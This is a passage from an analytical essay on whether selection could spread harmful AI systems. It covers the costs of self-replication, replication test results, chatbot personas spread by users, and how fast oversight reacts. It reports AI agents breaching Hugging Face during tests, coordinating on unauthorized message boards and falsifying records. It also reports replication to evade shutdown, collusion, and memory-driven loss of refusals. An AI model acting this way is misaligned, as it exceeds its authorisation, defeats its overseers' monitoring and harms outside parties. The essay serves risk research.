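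Cappelen and his co-authors appeal to selection in their case against relying on AI systems' goals. They argue that even if some powerful systems are indifferent to people and leave them alone, as one might hope, there will be strong selection pressure to design others that are not indifferent. People want AI workers that pursue long-term goals and benefit some people more than others. A company's AI will work for the company, and an army's AI for its country. Such systems can be expected to come into serious conflict with at least some humans.

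This argument is consistent with most of the skeptics' objection. The danger comes from AI systems that do what their owners want, so it would exist even if buyers didn't reward deceit or disobedience.

The published criticism comes from Svarc's *Defending Alignment*, which accepts that there will be pressure against indifference to humanity but denies that much follows from it. The argument also needs the premise that powerful AI systems will destroy humanity if they are not indifferent to it, which Svarc sees no reason to believe. Nation-states also pursue long-term goals, favor some people over others and come into conflict, but these facts alone don't make it likely that they will destroy humanity. Anyone who thinks it likely would have to describe a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them.

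Svarc argues that instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, doesn't supply the missing step because it doesn't show how much power an agent will seek or what it will give up to get it. A father needs some resources to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always best for him. Svarc also argues that if economic incentives work against indifferent AI, there should be much stronger incentives against AI that wants to destroy humanity. Svarc suggests that the selection argument works better against the hope of a ban, because demand for useful AI makes research harder to stop.

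Svarc is right about the missing premise, and Cappelen and his co-authors would need to supply it. The reversed argument is less secure. Developers have a strong incentive not to build an AI that wants to destroy humanity, but this incentive affects only the dispositions they can detect, and it is much weaker for smaller harms that fall on outsiders. A passenger who chooses the safer airline protects himself, but when someone buys an aggressive trading agent or a persuasive campaign writer, the buyer benefits while other people, who have no say in the choice, bear most of the harm.

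## What it costs an AI system to copy itself

An AI system that copied itself would no longer depend on laboratories or buyers to choose it, but it would still need a computer to run on. A reader commenting on Boudry's blog argued that every processor in the world has an owner who wants it for something else, so a feral AI would have to steal a lot of computing power without anyone noticing. Boudry agreed and pointed to computer viruses and worms, which have spread since the 1980s without taking over the internet.

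A computer virus is a small program that runs on ordinary machines, whereas an advanced AI model needs expensive hardware. The objection is therefore stronger for large models than the comparison with viruses suggests. But some things that spread through AI systems are only a few pages of text, and the objection is much weaker for them.

### Copying the file and running the copy

Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has one trillion parameters. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the open models tested. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, a model of this size would take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary consumer hard drive. At 16 bits per parameter, it would take up about two terabytes.

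Moving the file is slow on a modest connection but not expensive. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits a second. A home connection that uploads at 10 megabits a second would take more than nine days, while a link of 10 gigabits a second between two data centers would take about 13 minutes.

Running the copy costs far more. To answer at a useful speed, a model needs its parameters in the fast memory of accelerators, the specialized chips that do most AI computation. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 accelerators has 1,128 gigabytes of this memory. The trillion-parameter model's parameters take up about 1,000 of these, and the rest holds temporary data about the text the model is working on. A server with eight of the older H100s has only 640 gigabytes, so it couldn't hold the model unless someone compressed it further. A copy on new hardware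 therefore needs roughly a whole server for as long as it runs.

Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an earlier edition of Liu and colleagues' report, includes DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). This saves computation but not much memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

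A copy could save money by leaving its parameters on a disk and reading them as needed. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 would have to read 37 gigabytes for each token, which takes about seven seconds on a disk that reads 5 gigabytes a second, so a 500-word answer would take more than an hour. Keeping the most frequently used parameters in faster memory would help, but a copy this slow would struggle to earn money or to respond when someone tried to remove it.

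The cost of another copy also depends on whether a server is already running the model. One server can handle many conversations at once, so a company that runs a model can start another agent on it for very little money. A system that has to set up its parameters somewhere new faces the full cost.

### When a self-funding population grows

Suppose each feral copy sells its work, pays for its server from the income, and saves the rest until it can afford to start another copy. Whether the population grows depends on four quantities.

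- *I* is a copy's income per hour.
- *C* is its running cost per hour.
- *K* is the cost of starting a new copy, such as deposits, setup and failed attempts.
- *r* is the rate at which copies shut down, for whatever reason. On average, a copy lasts 1/*r* hours.

A copy saves *I* − *C* dollars an hour, which pays for (*I* − *C*)/*K* new copies an hour. The population grows only if

(I − C)/K > r

Suppose a copy earns $30 an hour, pays $20 an hour for its server and needs $2,000 to start a successor. It saves $10 an hour, so it can start 0.005 copies an hour. If nobody removed any copies, the population would double about every 139 hours, or just under six days. But if copies last five days on average, each saves only $1,200, which is enough for 0.6 of a successor, and the population shrinks. A copy has to survive for 200 hours, a little over eight days, to replace itself.

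The outcome is sensitive to every one of these assumptions. The table changes one figure at a time.

| Income per hour | Running cost per hour | Start-up cost | Average life needed to break even | Result if copies last five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $20 | $2,000 | 8.3 days | Halves every 8.7 days |
| $25 | $20 | $2,000 | 16.7 days | Halves every 5.0 days |
| $30 | $10 | $2,000 | 4.2 days | Doubles every 17.3 days |
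| $30 | $20 | $500 | 2.1 days | Doubles every 2.5 days |

These figures are assumptions, not market prices. Rents for large servers vary with the chip, the provider and the length of the contract, and any estimate of what an unsupervised agent could earn is mostly guesswork. The table shows that a modest change in one figure can turn decline into growth, so the cost objection requires estimates of income and survival as well as evidence that hardware is expensive.

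The calculation assumes that income stays the same however many copies there are, which favors the feral AI. In practice, the copies would compete for the same work. Suppose they last ten days on average, and every additional 100 copies reduce each copy's income by $1 an hour. A copy then needs to save about $8.33 an hour to replace itself, so growth stops when income falls to $28.33 an hour, at about 167 copies.

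Legitimate businesses would compete with the copies too. If anyone can download the model, hosting companies can sell the same work, and they can buy hardware in bulk and keep it busy with many customers. Competition among them pushes the price toward their costs, which are probably lower than a feral copy's. A feral copy doing honest work might therefore earn no surplus, and without one the population can't grow, even if its members hide well.

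A copy can avoid some of this competition through fraud or theft. A copy on stolen hardware pays no rent, and one that earns its income from scams doesn't have to match the prices of hosting companies. But both give someone a reason to look for the copy and shut it down, so they lower *C* or raise *I* but also raise *r*.

The growth condition also favors small models. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, transfers in about 11 minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, and runs on a single good graphics card. If selection ever acted on self-funding copies, it would favor the cheapest model that could still cover its own costs, which might be much less capable than the most advanced one. This is a reason to doubt that competition among feral systems would automatically favor the most powerful.

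### Tests of replication

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, has a set of 20 tests, called RepliBench, that measure the skills an AI system would need to copy itself. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

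The leading models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power. They had more trouble getting a copy to run on new hardware and keeping it there. In the growth condition, persistence corresponds to a low *r*, which a population needs as much as income.

This order of difficulty may be only weak evidence against the cost objection, according to which money is the main obstacle. The tests are simplified versions of real tasks, and earning money in them could be much easier than making a steady profit. AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected.

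A 60 percent success rate on separate tasks can mean a much lower rate for the whole process. If replication took four independent steps and each succeeded 60 percent of the time, only about 13 percent of attempts would succeed. If every attempt cost the full $2,000, a successful copy would cost about $15,400. A copy that saved $10 an hour would then have to survive for more than two months to replace itself. An agent that could retry a failed step without starting over would spend less per successful copy.

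Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, tested replication under different conditions, in which agents had to keep an online service running under heavy demand and nobody told them to copy themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* sorts models into three zones, which are green (the risk is manageable in routine use), yellow (the model needs stronger safeguards) and red (developers should stop). For self-replication, most of the 18 models were green, a few reasoning models were yellow and none were red.

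Liu and colleagues write that larger models within a family had a higher risk of replicating, but that some very capable models stayed within their limits. Tight resources suppressed replication in some models, though threats of shutdown could bring it back. The suppression mildly supports the argument that resource demands limit copying.

For the 2026 edition, Liu and colleagues made the conditions harsher. An automated process kept shutting down copies of the agent's service, which the agent had been instructed to keep available. To succeed fully, the agent had to create a separate copy that the process did not reach. Of 21 model variants, 14 never did this, and the best did it in 70 percent of its runs.

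Most of the failures had causes other than an inability to make copies. In at least some runs, 18 of the 21 variants started an additional copy, but many started it where the automated process would shut it down. Eleven variants sometimes exceeded three copies. The agents used a group of computers already available to them at no charge, but renting hardware for every unnecessary copy would have bankrupted them.

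The small models tested, which would take the fewest resources to copy, were not competent enough to persist. Qwen3-8b, with 8 billion parameters, started additional copies in 60 percent of its runs but never completed the task. Mistral Small, with 24 billion, started copies in every run but also never completed it.

These results are weak evidence about the present. The Shanghai replication tests used no model released after May 2025, and AISI's figures also end in 2025. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face's systems. Breaking into systems is different from setting up and paying for a copy, but it suggests that the older scores understate what current agents can do. Cost is also largely untested, because the Shanghai agents never had to pay for anything and AISI's agents dealt with simplified versions of the problem. Neither set of tests shows whether a copy could earn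 more than it spends.

### Copies that people pay for

The most important reply to the cost objection is that an AI system doesn't have to pay for its own copies. A company that sells access to a model buys the servers and runs more copies as it gains customers. The growth condition still applies, but the income comes from customers' subscriptions, which gives the company a strong incentive to keep the copies running.

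People who download an open-weight model also pay for the storage, hardware and electricity to run it, and the developer may not know about the copy. Liu and colleagues cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, showing that open models accounted for about a third of all its tokens in late 2025. AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. A capability that starts out on a few companies' servers can therefore reach anyone with suitable hardware within a year, without any model having to steal anything or earn money.

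Hendrycks's argument is mainly about copying that companies willingly pay for, because they adopt whichever agents perform best. The cost objection applies only to the later part of his story, in which systems multiply without human approval.

But people also choose the copies they pay for, so Boudry and Friederich's objection about human control applies to those copies instead of the objection about cost. Each objection therefore covers some of the cases the other misses. A system that satisfies its users can spread without earning its own money, but users can reject it, and a system that escapes their choices has to find its own money or hardware.

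This division is less reliable when an AI system influences the person who pays. Another of Boudry's readers suggested that the unit of selection might be a person and an AI together, so that bad intentions and market pressure are part of the process from the start. Harmful results could then spread long before any AI acts independently. Boudry accepted this but replied that people with tools are not new, and that societies have always developed defenses against those who misuse them.

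His answer works for scammers who use AI on other people, but it works less well if the system also shapes what its own user wants. Dogs influence their breeders' judgment to some extent, since puppies are appealing, but a chatbot, unlike a dog, can argue for its own continuation. Its user might keep paying for it or pass it on for reasons the chatbot supplied.

### Agents made of text

An AI agent can copy itself without copying its language model. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) describes this possibility for agents that run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out long tasks on its user's computer. These agents differ from one another in their personality and instructions, which are stored in about 50 kilobytes of text files. OpenClaw is free to download, and the language model runs on a company's servers.

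The files are about 20 million times smaller than the trillion-parameter model, so even a slow home connection can send them in a fraction of a second. The new agent has the same personality and roughly the same aims as the old one, although neither has touched the parameters of a language model. An owner might ask for a second agent for an innocent reason, such as getting work done on another machine. The worry is about agents that copy themselves without supervision.

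In this case, *K* is close to zero, but *C* is not, because someone has to pay for every request to the language model. Suppose an agent costs $5 to start, spends $1.00 an hour and earns $1.05. It saves enough for a successor in 100 hours, so the population grows if agents last longer than about four days. Cheap copying therefore lets a population grow on a very small profit. But an agent that earned only $0.95 an hour would run out of money, however cheap it was to copy, unless someone else covered its losses.

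*Personality Self-Replicators* reports that many attempts at self-funding fail and some succeed, but that real success is hard to distinguish from hype because people sell guides to making money with OpenClaw. It predicts that agents will compete well for work they can do, because they can afford to charge much less than a person. They would also compete with other agents, including those whose users pay their bills, and this would keep prices low.

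Text files also change easily, so these agents could provide plenty of variation for selection. In a 48-hour experiment, Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents revise their own personality files while reading and posting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents on more capable models changed their files more, and agents that started with strict safety instructions mostly left them unchanged.

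They then gave a file that one agent had revised to agents on four different models and tried to trick them with hidden instructions on 30 web pages. With the revised file, the four models fell for between one and six fewer tricks than before. The improvement is reassuring but small, and Moltbook had an unusual number of posts about security at the time. In the terms of the Price equation, the experiment measured change during transmission rather than selection, because no file spread by outcompeting another.

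An agent made of text depends on other people's services in a way that a model on its own server doesn't. The company that provides the language model can refuse the agent's requests, the hosting company can delete it, and payment services can cut off its money. *Personality Self-Replicators* compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses and does not expect such agents to threaten humanity's survival. It warns that shutdown becomes harder if an agent can switch to an open model or to a host that ignores complaints. But in that case, someone has to pay for a server.

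### Chatbot personas that users spread

Some text may spread through AI systems without any agent. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes chatbot characters that encouraged their users to spread them. Users came to believe that a chatbot had "awakened", often after pasting in a prompt from the internet, and then posted long messages on its behalf. Lopez calls these characters Spiral Personas because spirals recurred in their writing.

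Some users published "seeds", which are prompts designed to bring out similar characters in other people's chats. Others saved "spores", which are collections of text that define a particular character so that it can continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Making a copy takes the user a minute, and the chatbot company pays for the computation, so the cost objection does not apply here.

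It is much less clear that the personas were really reproducing. Lopez read hundreds or possibly thousands of Reddit accounts by hand. She reports that cases appeared slowly in early 2025, increased suddenly at the beginning of April and declined in August. She doesn't give counts or a comparison with ordinary users, and she was looking for accounts that fit the pattern. Her survey is good evidence that such personas existed and that people shared prompts for them, but poor evidence of how common they were or how fast they spread.

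Lopez also tried a few of the seeds herself. They produced a persona of the right kind about half the time, even on a newer model that users considered less suitable. This is her best evidence of heredity, since it shows that the text can carry the trait from one chat to another. However, she thinks that GPT-4o produced these personas without any special prompt, and that their main themes arose independently in most cases. So two personas might resemble each other because they came from the same model, not because one descended from the other.

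Godfrey-Smith's condition for heredity suggests a test. If seeds pass on traits, a persona should resemble the one whose seed produced it more than it resembles a Spiral Persona picked at random. Lopez's survey doesn't measure this. The personas' history also fits a common source at least as well as it fits contagion. Nearly all the cases go back to ChatGPT, and the decline coincided with OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o on August 7, 2025. If most large models can sustain a persona once it exists, as Lopez believes, a population that could maintain itself by copying should have moved to other models, but it mostly didn't. The evidence isn't decisive, because OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days and some new cases appeared later.

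CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, which describes the same phenomenon, reports that the personas began a project in about 30 percent of cases. If these projects were the only way for the personas to spread, each would have to lead to more than three new cases on average to keep the number of cases steady. Many of the projects were manifestos or campaigns for AI rights, which might not produce any new personas.

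One commenter on Lopez's post objected that the users may have believed they were helping a conscious being in trouble, in which case they acted out of misguided kindness and not because of a parasite. Lopez answered that a parasite is still a parasite when its host has good intentions. They can both be right, because a text can spread by appealing to kindness. But the commenter is right that any prediction about which texts will spread has to explain why people choose to pass them on.

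*Persona Parasitology*, a reply to Lopez, argues that the pattern of text is what gets copied and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A friendly and sincere persona could therefore belong to a pattern that harms its users as it spreads. The essay predicts that patterns which depend on long relationships with users will become fairly mild, because a user who breaks down can't keep the relationship going. It expects that patterns spread through public posts can do more harm, and that those spread through the training data of later models could do the most, because they need a user only long enough to upload the text.

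The essay also says that if the personas still looked alike in late 2026, with the same themes and the same kinds of users, this would count against its argument by suggesting that selection on them was weak. That date has arrived, but a proper check would require counts of different kinds of persona over time, which Lopez's survey doesn't contain. The essay allows that a small population with generations of days or weeks may not have had enough time to diverge.

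### Where cost is a barrier

Cost restricts each kind of replicator to a different degree.

| Replicator | Who pays | Is cost a barrier? |
|---|---|---|
| Large model on rented hardware | The system itself | Yes, unless it earns a steady surplus |
| Large model on stolen hardware | The hardware's owner | Less so, but theft makes removal more likely |
| Commercial or downloaded model | Companies and users | No, as long as people want it |
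| Agent made of text files | Its owner, or the agent itself | Hardly for copying, but still for running |
| Prompt or persona | Users and chatbot companies | Almost none |

The replicators that are easiest to copy also depend most on people. A persona disappears if chatbot companies stop serving the models that produce it or if users lose interest, and an agent made of text needs a company to answer its requests. A large model on its own server could run without such companies or users, but it would have to keep paying for the server. The cost objection is narrow, but it is still useful because it is strongest against this kind of replicator, which would be the hardest to control.

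The argument from cost will probably weaken. AISI notes that the cost of developing a model of a given ability has fallen quickly. Better software around a model can also make it cheaper to use. In one set of AISI's cybersecurity tasks, an improved version of this software reached the same success rate with about 13 percent of the tokens, so the same server could do between seven and eight times as much work. A feral copy that could sell the extra work would earn more for the same rent. But legitimate providers would benefit too, and their lower prices would reduce what the copy could charge.

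## Generation time against the speed of human oversight

Skeptics also argue that people will notice a harmful trait long before selection has spread it. Selection usually takes many rounds of copying to make a rare trait common, and many more to build a complex one. Laboratories release new models weeks or months apart, and between releases their staff can test a model, retrain it or withdraw it. The objection depends on the time between generations, which can be short when copying takes few resources.

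Hendrycks replies that the number of generations matters, not the number of years. Natural selection often needs hundreds or thousands of years to change a biological population noticeably, but he expects that several generations of AI could pass in a few minutes.

### How long a favored variant takes to spread

Suppose a population of AI systems contains two variants, and one leaves 1 + *s* successors for each one the other leaves, where *s* is the favored variant's advantage. If that variant's share of the population is *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each generation multiplies these odds by 1 + *s*.

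At a share of 1 percent, the odds are 1/99, and at 99 percent they are 99. To get from one to the other, the odds have to grow by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is 9.19, so the number of generations needed is

n = 9.19/ln(1 + s)

With an advantage of 5 percent, this comes to about 188 generations. With 20 percent, it comes to about 50.

To convert generations into time, we need to estimate how long one lasts. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of AI capability. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader kept it for about seven weeks. The table uses seven weeks as a rough generation length for commercial models and compares it with daily and hourly copying.

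| Advantage (*s*) | Generations from 1% to 99% | At seven weeks each | At one day each | At one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 188 | 25 years | 6 months | 8 days |
| 0.2 | 50 | 7 years | 7 weeks | 2 days |
| 1 | 13 | 21 months | 13 days | 13 hours |
| 9 | 4 | 6 months | 4 days | 4 hours |

The objection is strong for small advantages and commercial models. Over the 17 changes of leader, a variant with a 5 percent advantage would have grown from 1 percent of the population to about 2.3 percent. Seven weeks is probably also too short an estimate of generation time. The new leader often comes from a different company, so it isn't a direct successor, and Epoch AI counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Releases within a single company's line come more slowly. Epoch AI's data include five successors to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 between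 May 2025 and May 2026, or one about every 74 days. At that pace, 188 generations would take 38 years.

These figures cover the spread of one variant that already exists. A complex trait might require ten improvements, each arising only after the previous one had spread. That would take about 1,880 generations, or about 250 years at seven weeks per generation. It would take less time if several improvements spread at once.

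Luck also matters at this level, because the formula assumes a population large enough for chance to average out, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. Even in a large population, a single new variant with a 5 percent advantage usually disappears early. In the standard model, where the number of successors varies at random, it has only about a 9 percent chance of becoming established.

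However, the objection is much weaker if advantages are large. An AI company can copy a rival's successful design within months, and a variant that leaves ten times as many successors needs only four generations to spread widely. Developers would probably notice such a variant, but they might not notice a harmful trait that came with it, such as a slightly greater willingness to exceed its authority. That trait would spread just as fast, even if it gave no advantage of its own.

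### What counts as a generation

Hendrycks considers it possible for AI systems to go through a billion generations in a human lifetime, which would mean one about every two and a half seconds for 80 years. He gets to such numbers partly by treating fast modification as fast evolution, but a modification isn't a generation. A system that tries 1,000 changes in an hour and keeps the best one has gone through one generation with 1,000 variants.

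A generation also has to last long enough for differences between variants to affect which of them get copied. An agent that competes for customers needs time to win or lose them. The Darwin Gödel Machine involved no customers, but each new agent still had to work through a set of coding tasks to get a score. A self-funding copy has to save enough to pay for its successor. In the earlier example, a copy that saved $10 an hour needed 200 hours to do this, and 188 generations of that length would take more than four years.

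Hourly generations are more plausible for things that are easy to copy and quick to judge, such as prompts, notes and small programs. The objection therefore applies well to commercial model lines, which change slowly, but poorly to the text and code that surround a model.

### How quickly people reacted in 2026

The number of generations that pass before anyone intervenes depends on how fast people respond. The attack on Hugging Face is a detailed example, with dates from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

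| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. |
| July 5 | After a second alert, staff found a compromised internal service and took it offline. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. |
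| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 19 | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face and began to contain it. |

Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected it. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

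OpenAI took eight days to detect a problem after the compromise of Hugging Face began. Containing the agents took 55 days from the observations in late May, longer than a leading model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index.

Slow alerts explain only part of this delay. The June 27 alert came one day after agents had compromised the internal service. Investigators correctly traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but misjudged how serious it was. In early July, according to OpenAI, incident response leaders still didn't recognize the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

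In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents in which their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic made its disclosure on July 30 about tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The announcement therefore came at least three months after the earliest of these tests, but Anthropic may have discovered the problem before announcing it, so the gap doesn't show how long detection took.

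### How good the checks have to be

Delays like these matter much more when generations are short. Suppose a harmful variant has an advantage *s*, and every *n* generations a check removes a fraction *d* of the harmful copies and none of the harmless ones. The harmful variant declines only if

(1 + s)ⁿ(1 − d) < 1

The table extends the earlier calculation, in which developers tested every generation. It shows what a 5 percent advantage requires if developers check every eight days, the time OpenAI took to notice the attack. A model line with seven-week generations needs only one check per generation.

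| Generation length | Generations between checks | Harmful copies that each check must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1 | More than 4.8% |
| One day | 8 | More than 32% |
| One hour | 192 | More than 99.99% |

Even poor checks are enough for commercial models. When systems are copied hourly, a harmful variant can grow from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent before the next check, so even almost perfect checks are not enough.

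OpenAI has since promised to respond faster. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes when the company's systems detect a problem, and that unresolved issues will pause the work automatically. If that worked as planned, people could intervene within one hourly generation, and the checks would again have to remove only about 5 percent of the harmful copies each time. But the promise covers only OpenAI's own research systems, not models other people downloaded or agents running elsewhere.

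### Whether the incidents involved evolution

The 2026 incidents show how quickly people react, but they are not good examples of natural selection. The best evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study of the Hugging Face attack conducted on behalf of METR. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The number of agents grew because OpenAI launched new batches for its tests, not because successful agents made more copies of themselves.

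The agents did pass information to later arrivals. About ten hours after one agent started the main message board, another agent with the same task found it. The founder gave the newcomer a summary of its research. The newcomer adopted a version of the founder's name and later organized hundreds of other agents. Later agents also reused methods that earlier ones had posted. This was horizontal transmission, in which traits pass between lineages and not only from parent to offspring.

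Whether it was also selection depends on what counts as an individual. The messages varied, agents copied some and ignored others, and the copies resembled the originals, so the messages met Lewontin's conditions for selection, at least loosely. But the agents chose methods mostly by reasoning about what would work, so the outcome was due more to planning than to the accumulation of small accidental improvements.

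Agents may also have inherited the habit of leaving messages through training. OpenAI writes that the agents that set up a message board on July 8 ran on a model it had trained while an earlier board was in use. If using the earlier board had helped agents earn reward, training would have strengthened the habit, and the model would still have had it in July. The timing fits this explanation, but agents that could work out how to leave messages in May could also have worked it out again in July without inheriting the habit.

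Evolution is even less necessary to explain Anthropic's cases. Anadolu Agency describes several models in tests that people had set up incorrectly. A capable agent with a task and an accidental route to the internet could cause such a breach in its first generation.

### Agents that change between releases

People can inspect a model between releases only if it stays the same after release. But many agents save notes about earlier tasks, revise their instructions or write new tools, and these changes can affect safety within a few rounds.

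*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents before and after such changes. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied how an agent's experience of rewards, or of other agents' success, weakens habits that developers trained into it. The table gives some of their results.

| Experiment | Rounds | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent saves lessons from past tasks (Shao and colleagues) | 3 | Refusals of harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
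| Program searches for a better way to organize a coding agent's work (Shao and colleagues) | 20 | Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |
| Math agent sees that it can solve easy problems without its coding tool (Han and colleagues) | 5 | Tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2% |
| Eight agents decide whether to collude and see the results (Han and colleagues, one run) | 3 | Colluding agents rose from 5 to 7 to 8 |

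The changes were much faster than selection for a small advantage would produce. In the first experiment, the odds that the agent would not refuse a harmful request rose about 140-fold in three rounds. A variant with a 5 percent advantage would need about 100 generations for the same change in its odds. The agent may fail at a harmful request it accepts, so a stricter measure is the share of harmful requests that succeeded, which rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

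This first experiment involved learning, not selection between rival agents. The agent solved real software problems, summarized the strategies that had worked, and read those summaries before new tasks. Its parameters never changed, and no copy of it outcompeted another.

The search for a better procedure was selection in the full sense. The program started with a one-step procedure in which a model wrote an answer, then generated modified procedures, tested them on coding problems and developed the more successful ones further. The winning procedure produced three answers and combined them, which looked harmless. But Shao and colleagues found that the combining step could favor the more detailed answer, which could do more damage when the request was harmful. People had chosen the test and left safety out of it, so this was breeding with an incomplete criterion rather than blind selection.

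The math agent is a weaker example of a safety problem. Han and colleagues had trained it with rewards for using a coding tool, which required more resources than reasoning alone but helped on hard problems. After working on easy problems that it could solve without the tool, the agent stopped using it on hard ones too, and its accuracy on these fell from 59.2 to 45.2 percent. GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, reduced its tool use less, from 58.6 to 47.1 percent. The agents learned a bad habit from unrepresentative experience, but the habit was not especially selfish.

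The collusion experiment is closer to selection, although no agent reproduced or dropped out. Each agent started with one unit of capital. If at least four of the eight colluded, the colluders' capital grew by 20 percent. If fewer did, the colluders lost 20 percent, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. All agents then saw everyone's choices and the results. In the run shown in the table, the odds of collusion rose from 5:3 to 7:1 after one round, a factor of 4.2. If we treat strategies rather than agents as the individuals, a strategy that others imitate has left successors, so selection in the minimal sense has occurred.

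This kind of spread can also work in people's favor. When collusion required six or eight agents, early attempts failed and the collusion rate fell over the three rounds, often to nearly zero. Han and colleagues' results suggest that designers of the setting can influence which behavior spreads, provided they know in advance which behavior to make unprofitable.

The objection about generations is weak when agents change through learning and imitation. Its premise may still be true, because cumulative selection does need many generations. But a harmful habit can spread much faster in these ways, so a long interval between model releases offers little protection unless someone checks the agents between rounds.

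The right time to check is also hard to predict. Shao and colleagues followed a customer service agent with a memory for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its safety stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and inferred that refunds lead to good ratings. In models that retrained themselves, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps.

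On the other hand, changes in memory are easy to reverse. In 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, top models given misleading records of past success chose harmful shortcuts more than 60 percent of the time. Without those records, none of the models did so. A company that noticed the problem could restore its original agent by deleting the memory. Even a simple instruction to treat memories as references, not rules, raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 percent. Changes to parameters were harder to undo. Additional safety training raised one self-trained model's score on a safety test only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original score.

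### If AI systems do the research

AI systems that take over more of AI research could shorten the time between model releases. How much they shorten it depends on which part of the work takes longest.

Suppose a seven-week generation consists of three weeks of research and programming, three weeks of computation for training and one week of safety testing. If AI makes the research and programming ten times as fast, a generation takes 4.3 weeks, and a variant with a 5 percent advantage spreads in about 15 and a half years instead of 25. If testing also becomes ten times as fast, the spread takes about 12 years. Even if research and testing took no time, the spread would take almost 11 years because each generation would still need three weeks of computation. These durations are invented, and automated research could also find ways to train models faster. But as long as each generation requires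 a large training run, generations can't be as short as an hour.

Some systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, improve without a new training run by changing their notes, instructions or surrounding code. Automation would shorten generations much more for these systems, which laboratories are also least likely to inspect as if they were new models.

Oversight can become faster too. If the time between checks and the length of a generation both fall by half, the same number of generations passes between checks, so selection has no more effect between checks than before. Skeptics can therefore fairly object that Hendrycks assumes AI development will speed up while human oversight stays at its present pace.

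The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows both the promise and the limits of faster oversight. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to analyze. They could cover this much material only by giving much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Reading faster also does not protect an automated overseer from falsified records. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had successfully falsified part of the record, though only on a small scale.

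Fast oversight also helps only if it is turned on. OpenAI writes that the safeguards it uses in its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe, but the agents in the tests ran without them. OpenAI had turned off some protections to measure what the models could do at their most capable.

The slowest step in oversight may be deciding to stop. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert and people reviewed it, all within about a day, but the test continued. An automatic pause would take this decision away from whoever is on call. But it would also interrupt harmless work, and a company under pressure to finish its next model might adjust the system so that it rarely pauses anything.

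## Selection among systems that copy themselves without approval

Skeptics and their opponents agree that selection among AI systems that copy themselves without approval could be dangerous. But selection can only act on inherited differences, and a population of these copies might start with none.

### Exact copying

Computers can copy a model without error, whereas a human child is born with several dozen new mutations. Suppose a model made a million exact copies of itself. The copies might still behave differently, because they would meet different circumstances and because language models choose their words partly at random. Some would find unguarded servers and leave many successors, but those successors would have the same parameters as all the others. The covariance between fitness and any inherited trait in the Price equation would therefore be zero.

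Replication alone is weak evidence that evolution is near. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* holds that computers can't evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate without human help and keep getting better at it. A single system that improves itself is not replicating. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues cite one study in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt and another in which they did so by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities make evolution possible. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that they were more cautious in their original paper, where they noted that known agents could not fully replicate themselves and that people still maintain the systems.

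### The error threshold

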